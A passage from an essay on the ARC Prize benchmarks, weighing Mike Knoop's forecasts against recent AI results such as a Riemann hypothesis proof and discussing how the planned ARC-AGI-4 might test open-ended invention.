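Knoop wrote that current models reason well only in areas they know a lot about, while human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way, and that researchers needed to find out how to separate reasoning from knowledge. He probably overstated the contrast, since people also reason badly about subjects they know nothing about. Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against his view of the models, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it found a way to separate reasoning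 from knowledge or simply trained a better model.

The open competition provides clearer evidence, since contestants have to explain their methods. Frieder, for example, got high scores on both tests by combining existing techniques, and doesn't credit any single one. This suggests that engineering mattered more than new ideas, at least for someone who starts with a strong open model. It doesn't show how much new thinking went into the model itself.

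In the same review, Knoop predicted more broadly that exciting results would arrive steadily over the next 12 to 24 months as people found problems that suited AI. He also wrote that machines that adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. His prediction of exciting results came true well within that period. By December 2026, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was citing OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

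Those proofs make the second forecast look too confident, but they don't clearly refute it. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis in the nineteenth century, so nobody had to invent the question. Whether the proof was efficient or changed the paradigm depends on what Knoop meant by those words.

### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize is developing a fourth version and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation, and their paper sketches how their solver might attempt it.

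ARC Prize explained in its report on Astra that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do in the real world has neither. The foundation therefore wanted to study how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to create a better one. AI safety researchers have long worried about recursive self-improvement because it could make AI advance faster than people can control it.

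The mathematical results explain part of the choice. ARC Prize now accepts that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. If so, the remaining human advantage may be in finding the problem or a new way to think about it. ARC Prize's page on the benchmark says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that hard to defend for discovery in the ordinary sense, so the claim now depends largely on what "open-ended" means.

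Invention will be harder to score than the earlier tests. A grid is right or wrong, and a game has a winning state, but a new idea has no answer key. The tester has to decide whether the idea is any good and whether it is new, which is difficult to tell when the model was trained on most of what people have published. Novelty search, a method that one speaker at ARC Prize's October summit helped create, rewards a program for producing something different instead of for getting closer to a goal. It can measure difference automatically, but that doesn't show whether an idea is useful.

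The plan also fits badly with Chollet's end condition. The first three versions used tasks that ordinary people could do, which is why AI's failures were so embarrassing. Most people have never had an original idea in science or mathematics. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such ideas, it will no longer compare AI with ordinary people, and a low score will be weak evidence about whether Chollet's condition has been met. ARC Prize could avoid this by testing for small inventions, such as a new use for a familiar tool or a workaround when the usual method fails. People come up with these every day, and the test could still record how many people succeed.
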